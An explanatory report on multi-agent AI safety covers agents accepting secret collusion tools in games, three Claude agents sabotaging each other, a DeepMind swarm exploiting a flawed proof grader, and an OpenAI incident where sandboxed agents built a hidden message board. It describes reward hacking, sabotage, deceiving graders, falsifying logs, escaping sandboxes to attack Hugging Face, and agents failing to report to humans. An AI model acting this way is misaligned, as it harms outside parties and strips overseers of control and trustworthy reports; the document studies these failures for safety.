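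The offers came in two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and claim they match a target card, and the next player can challenge the claim. A player who loses a challenge is more likely to be eliminated. In Cleanup, players collect apples that grow only if somebody keeps the river clean. Players can also freeze each other for a few steps.

Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Zeng and Rudzicz then changed the wording of the offer. The table shows acceptance rates for six of the models, with the secret channel first and the secret hint second. The last column gives the rates for two useful tools openly available to all players.

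| Model | Described as unfair | Neutral description | With an ethical warning | Fair tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0%, 0% | 100%, 49% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0%, 0% | 58%, 90% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 3%, 0% | 96%, 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100%, 98% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 16% | 100%, 100% |
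| Mistral 7B | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 81%, 83% | 100%, 100% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5 72B both refused the unfair tools, but Claude also refused the fair ones, which Qwen accepted. Claude's refusals are therefore weaker evidence than Qwen's of an objection to unfairness. Both models accepted secret tools that were described neutrally, although they rarely accepted harmless tools described in the same style. The responses of more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, depended on wording in the same way.

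An agent that accepts the tool when it is labelled unfair has knowingly chosen to disadvantage the other players. If the tool is described neutrally as a private channel, the agent may assume that the game allows it, especially since many games include private talks. Testing with the neutral description still matters for safety, because someone who wants agents to collude has no reason to call the tool unfair.

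Some models were also less likely to accept the secret hint without instructions to maximise their survival and points. GPT-4.1's acceptance fell from 100% to 14%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell to 24%. But GPT-4.1 still accepted the secret channel every time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted both tools.

The researchers tested whether an agent would accept an unfair hint by giving a single agent a description of the game and the offer. Whether accepting led to an alliance depended on the other agents in the group. GPT-4.1 always accepted the hint, but it usually chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to a working alliance. A group can therefore be safer than the member most willing to collude if others have to agree.

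Zeng and Rudzicz studied the effects on play in only four small open models. In Liar's Bar, players with a secret channel challenged other players' claims 31% of the time instead of 98%, and their average score rose from about 10 points per game to 32. Nearly three-quarters of their messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. In Cleanup, the players outside the alliance almost stopped cleaning the river or freezing anyone, and their scores levelled off.

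The secret hint in Liar's Bar told players not to challenge their partner, so the changes it caused came partly from agents following advice. The secret channel is a better test of what agents plan on their own. But the researchers compared games that had the channel with games that had no tools, so their results, like those of Nakamura and colleagues, don't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of extra communication.

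### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Agents can also do harm by competing when nobody wants them to. Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model access to one computer and asked each to rewrite the same program in a different language. The agents didn't know about each other at first, and only one version could end up running. Anthropic ran this test after seeing similar behaviour in real use, with 120 four-hour runs per model.

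With every model, the agents soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They began to protect their own work and sabotage each other's, for example by locking each other's accounts, repeatedly stopping each other's programs and disguising their own code as someone else's. Nobody had told them to attack anyone, but each agent saw its work disappear and treated the cause as an obstacle to following its instructions.

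Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes: force, when one agent locked the others out; passivity, when all but one gave up; a truce that all three accepted; and unsettled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

The 98% figure covers only how the runs ended. Mythos-class agents often locked the others out first, and in some runs they later reversed this and agreed to a truce. A person who relied on the computer could have lost work in the meantime. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action faster.

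In many of the truces, the agents did what a user would probably want. They recognised that their instructions conflicted, removed their harmful code, explained the problem and asked a person to decide. But in several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program performed best. The agent writing in Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour its own version, and the losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions. This ended the conflict, but the agents made a decision that should have been left to the users.

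Anthropic did not run a single-agent version. An agent given one of the three instructions would have had no rival, and an agent given all three would have seen the contradiction before starting work. The second agent could still have picked a language without asking, but it couldn't have locked out a rival. Three isolated agents, each with its own computer, would have finished three versions of the program and left the choice to their users.

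None of these comparisons would show whether the agents attacked because they faced other agents or because something kept undoing their work. An experimenter could test this by giving one agent the task and running a simple program that restores the old version every few minutes. If the agent disabled that program without asking whose it was, it would already have the disposition that led to sabotage in the group, and the other agents would have made things worse mainly by retaliating.

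## How cheating spreads through a group, and how agents resist it

An agent that discovers a way to cheat can use it on its own work, and in a group, other agents may learn it too. Some may use it while others object. Researchers have described two such cases from 2026 in detail. Google DeepMind gave 100 agents several ways to communicate and told them not to cheat. OpenAI tried to keep its agents apart, but they found a way to communicate.

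### How one discovery becomes everyone's

Suppose ten agents each have ten programming exercises, and the program that grades them has a flaw. One agent finds the flaw after 500,000 tokens of failed attempts. If the agents are isolated, it can cheat on ten exercises at most, and no other agent learns of the flaw. If its solution goes into a shared library, another agent can copy the method after reading perhaps 5,000 tokens, a hundredth of what the first agent used, and the agents could then cheat on all 100 exercises.

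Shared memory makes groups useful because one agent's finding saves the others from repeating the work. The finding also stays available after that agent stops running.

### A hundred agents and 71 problems

In *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind describe 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to press accounts, the agents played researchers at a conference and worked on 71 mathematical problems, from easy exercises to unsolved questions. They wrote their proofs in Lean, the proof checker from the software verification study described earlier.

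The agents could post on a public board, send each other private messages and read a shared library. Whenever the grading program accepted a proof, the software added it to the library and closed the problem, so only the first agent to submit got the credit. Under the agents' instructions, proofs had to be genuine, and any attempt to bypass the checks would earn nothing.

Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, explains that the grading program looked for forbidden commands and confirmed that Lean accepted the proof, but didn't fully check that the proof established the intended statement. An agent could therefore submit a valid proof of something trivial instead of proving the hard problem.

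The run began at 11:18, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. By 12:15 the agents had honestly solved 37 problems. An agent called prover-theta then found the flaw and saved the method in its notes. By 12:43 the grading program had accepted false proofs of the other 34 problems. Other agents learned the method mainly from the library, where they could use every false proof as an example, and later from private messages.

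The researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

| Group | Share of agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the instructions |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and warned others or complained |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on honest proofs |

Fourteen percent of the agents cheated, but most of the others did not know about the flaw. Of the 38 agents that knew about it, 14 (37%) used it. Even 37% may understate how often agents cheat when they can, because an agent that noticed the false proofs after the last problem had closed could no longer cheat.

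DeepMind's researchers set out to study how a large group collaborates, not to measure how often agents cheat. tbreak reports that the timeline comes from the first documented run and that independent runs produced the same split between cheaters, converts and objectors. The result was therefore probably not a fluke, but neither tbreak nor The Next Web reports how many runs there were or how much the shares varied.

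### Why some honest agents began to cheat

The agents that switched to cheating learned from the library that the rules were not enforced. One had at first feared losing all credit, but after it saw false proofs go through without consequences, it concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff."

Closing each problem after the first accepted proof also penalised honesty. An agent might work on a proof for half an hour, only for another agent to close the problem with a false one. The first agent would get no credit for the tokens it had spent and would have one fewer problem left to solve. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes the researchers' explanation that hesitant agents switched to cheating when they saw that "adherence to rules resulted in compute waste." One of these agents tried to compete by mathematics alone and gave up after repeatedly losing problems this way. Another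 noted an ethical dilemma in its log, then wrote that it had to cheat faster.

In the opinion experiments described earlier, agents followed a majority. Here the cheaters were always a small minority, but by the end, 34 of the 71 accepted proofs in the library were false. The 14% of agents who cheated had therefore produced nearly half of the examples that the others could study.

### Objectors without power

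Nobody had instructed the whistleblowers to check each other's work. After losing a difficult problem, an agent called prover-beta examined the library, recognised the false proofs and warned three other agents in private. It also filed formal complaints and stopped working until someone restored the system's integrity. Another agent, prover-rho, confirmed the flaw with its own test but didn't submit a false proof. It posted a public warning, reported the flaw and left the simulation.

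Several agents, including some that had cheated, also proposed fixes. They suggested comparing the statement an agent had proved with the intended one, instead of forbidding more commands. This was better auditing than in the business study, where the coding teams' reviewers approved harmful work that passed the existing tests.

None of this resistance stopped the cheating. The agents couldn't remove a false proof, reopen a problem or penalise anyone. They sent complaints to a feedback channel that they believed went directly to the organisers, but nobody read it until the run was over. Public warnings also risk spreading the cheating. Prover-rho's post named the kind of trick involved, which could have helped another agent copy it.

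### What a baseline would have to separate

None of the press accounts mentions a run with a single agent or with isolated agents, or a comparison at equal compute. Some of the damage didn't depend on communication. Once prover-theta had found the flaw, it could in principle have submitted all 34 false proofs by itself. The other agents that cheated made the process faster and brought the number of offenders to 14.

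Unlike DeepMind's agents, isolated agents would have no library to learn from. If each had its own copy of the problems, they would also have no rivals who could close a problem first. If fewer isolated agents cheated, an experimenter couldn't tell which difference was responsible. Separating the two effects requires four versions of the experiment, with and without the library for both agents who race for problems and agents who don't, all with the same total budget. If agents with a library but no race rarely copied false proofs, a simple change to the scoring would prevent much of the cheating without restricting communication.

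### The message board in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack vulnerable software. In each task, an agent had to retrieve a secret text, the "flag," by using a specific security flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Some of them ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

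The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, which evaluates AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

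All the sandboxes used the same server to install software, and agents found that they could leave messages on it. On the evening of 8 July, one agent decided that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Other agents found the request and replied:

| Time | Agents that had taken part | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours after the first message | 53 | 1,188 |
| 6 hours after | 76 | 1,953 |
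| End of 13 July | about 1,200 | over 70,000, including files |

Impossible tasks played a large part in the cheating. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had ever solved any of 198 tasks out of the 898 (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. This fits Bouke's model, in which an agent that can't succeed honestly and never gives up has more chances to break a rule.

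Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without attacking anything. They could have submitted it and passed, but some had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that a second check would examine their records and reject a flag obtained by cheating. The agents spent days trying to deceive this check. OpenAI's version didn't include one, and OpenAI found that the effort did not raise their scores.

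### How the agents organised themselves

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent joined with the same task as the board's founder. It had a much larger budget left, so the founder gave it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The new agent divided the problem into projects and sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to the new agent.

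The agents also developed rules. They named owners for shared files, asked others to hold off while they made changes, and allowed objections before risky steps. These rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to its plan and then went ahead. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

Only some inventions spread. At least three agents seem to have found ways to falsify records of their own commands before another agent published the method that the group adopted. METR suggests that the earlier agents didn't provide code that others could easily use, although its reconstructed times could also be wrong. Two agents also seem to have started the convention of personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart.

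Some experiments required an agent to risk its own task. Coordinators looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer. One agent that agreed reasoned that its chances were probably already close to zero. METR found many agents that helped with no expected benefit to themselves, and noticed none that simply used the others' work without contributing.

### Why hundreds joined the attack

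The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the search for information about the grader. On 11 July, one agent showed that it could obtain data from the company's servers, and others quickly left their projects to join in. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours, participation rose from about 20% to over 90%. About 700 agents took part in total.

METR used a language model to label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. It labeled 97 as wanting access to the grader or information about it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help the other agents. When asked for each agent's main reason, it chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

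METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to understand the grader, while OpenAI describes looking up solutions online as a main cause of the incident. These explanations overlap, because a record of an earlier attempt might contain a solution and also show how the grader had treated it. The percentages are rough because METR had no time to check the labels closely, and the labelling model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two models that took part in the attack.

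Many agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One of them continued anyway, reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Resistance was rare. One agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another objected to a third agent's plan to email the owner of a private dataset from a compromised account, and the third agent dropped the plan. METR searched all its records for agents that had considered telling a human about the hacking or cheating and found between three and six, but none of them did so. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to contact anyone.

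### Could one agent have done the same?

OpenAI writes that by pooling their work and computing power, the agents went "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone." METR judges that even a very long-lived single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones. Neither ran an experiment to test this or compared the group with one agent that had the same total compute.

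If each of the 1,200 agents used five million tokens, for example, such an agent would need six billion. METR notes that most of the records were very long, often many millions of tokens, but OpenAI removed figures on the agents' budgets from the report.

A lone agent could not have done everything the group did in one run, however many tokens it had. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it can't see how the grader treats that answer. Some agents on the board arranged for information about the grading to reach the others after their own runs had ended. This advantage comes from having many runs and a shared record, and doesn't require many agents at once, so agents running one at a time, with notes kept from run to run, could in principle have done the same experiments more slowly.

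METR also says that it is hard to judge the milestones' difficulty without more experiments, and that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents from their goals. By 13 July, the agents had still not found a general way past the grader they imagined. The group clearly accomplished a lot, but it may have used its compute badly.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 took part in the board. Comparing them with the agents that never found it would not isolate the effect of communication. The agents on the board mostly had tasks that no model had solved, and OpenAI reports that the ones behind the incident used an unusually large amount of reasoning. Either factor could explain a difference in behaviour. A fair comparison would give all agents the same tasks and budgets and randomize which ones could reach the board.

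Sharing notes seems to have helped agents break out of their restrictions, but single agents were already willing to try before the sharing began. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 May an agent whose task required files it couldn't reach tried to get around the block on internet access and failed. Agents began leaving each other notes a few days later, and by 26 May some had gained internet access, partly by using information from those notes.

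In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson uses the Hugging Face incident and two others to argue that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups. The Hugging Face incident only partly supports this, because many of the agents were looking for ways to cheat before they discovered the board, which gave them better means and a larger target.

### Why one group had more objectors

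About a quarter of DeepMind's agents objected to the cheating, while hardly any of OpenAI's did. The two groups differed in several ways that could explain this:

| | DeepMind's agents | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Official and open, plus private messages | Unauthorised |
| Effect of another agent's cheating | Took problems away from honest agents | Could help every agent pass |
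| Honest success | Possible on at least 37 of 71 problems | Probably impossible for most agents on the board |
| Way to report cheating | A feedback channel that nobody monitored | None that the agents could see |
| Human oversight | Researchers read the complaints afterwards | Staff saw early signs but did not stop the agents |

DeepMind's researchers emphasise the first difference. Because the library was open, honest agents could see the false proofs and organise against them. The second difference may matter just as much. DeepMind's honest agents had a selfish reason to complain because they lost problems to cheats. Prover-beta, for example, began its audit after losing a problem this way. On OpenAI's board, one agent's successful cheat benefited the others.

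The contrast doesn't show that open channels produce whistleblowers, because the agents also ran different models, and OpenAI's research model was unusually persistent. In addition, OpenAI's agents mostly found the board because they were already trying to cheat, so the group had few potential objectors from the start.

Oversight failed in both cases because nobody acted on the available information in time. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the server and resumed testing, but those leading the response didn't know how significant the messages were. OpenAI didn't link its agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after it had ended.

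### Monitored channels and graduated sanctions

DeepMind's researchers argue against cutting off communication, because agents without an official channel will look for a hidden one. The Hugging Face incident and a case from June 2026 both support this concern. In the June case, Clark reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on a German wiki during a task where they were supposed to read the internet but not write on it. They exchanged answers and ways around their restrictions.

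The researchers propose official channels that people and other agents can inspect. They also want agents to have ways to settle disputes, help make the rules and impose graduated sanctions, which start mild and get heavier with each offence. They take these ideas from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. In DeepMind's library, an agent's first false proof might be removed and the problem reopened, and after a third the agent might be suspended.

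In the market-division experiment described earlier, fines and suspensions changed the agents' behaviour and a written ban had little effect, which offers some support for sanctions. But software outside the group imposed those penalties. If the agents had to decide on penalties themselves, the outcome would depend on how many objected to the cheating. In DeepMind's run, the 24 whistleblowers would have outvoted the 14 cheats. On OpenAI's board, where over 90% of the established agents joined the attack, a vote would probably have approved it. OpenAI's agents already had rules and a way to veto each other's plans, and they used them mainly to organise the cheating.

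An open channel also helps only if someone reads it in time. In DeepMind's run, 62% of the agents never noticed the false proofs, although these were in a library open to all of them. Checking other agents' work uses tokens, so when agents compete to solve problems, one that audits the library falls behind those that ignore it, unless the organisers reward auditing.

The exploit spread mainly through the library. Holding each accepted proof back until it passed a stronger check would have stopped the exploit before any other agent had to decide whether to copy it, but would also have slowed sharing among honest agents. According to The Next Web, the researchers regard repairs to the grading program as an endless contest in which cheaters have the advantage. That may be true over many tasks, even though a better check would have stopped this exploit.

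OpenAI has chosen stronger isolation, tighter limits on internet access and more automated monitoring of agents' reasoning. It doesn't consider communication harmful in itself and trains some agents to work together. It believes the unauthorised messages began as a side effect of that training. If so, giving agents an official channel may not stop them from creating others. A monitored channel also gives agents that cheat a reason to talk elsewhere. DeepMind's agents didn't have that reason, because nobody was watching them during the run.

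Monitoring depends on records that agents can't change. About 7% of the records METR studied contained falsified commands or results. The falsifications METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out more skilful ones.

Groups that form by accident are a serious problem for experiments meant to isolate agents. OpenAI meant to keep the agents in its test isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages. An experimenter who assumes the agents are isolated, without checking shared servers and files for messages, could mistake the work of a group for the behaviour of individual agents. DeepMind's paper, as quoted by The Indian Express, claims that the choice is no longer between single-agent and multi-agent systems, but between groups that form by accident and groups designed with rules. That is too broad, since a single agent with no others nearby can't form a group.
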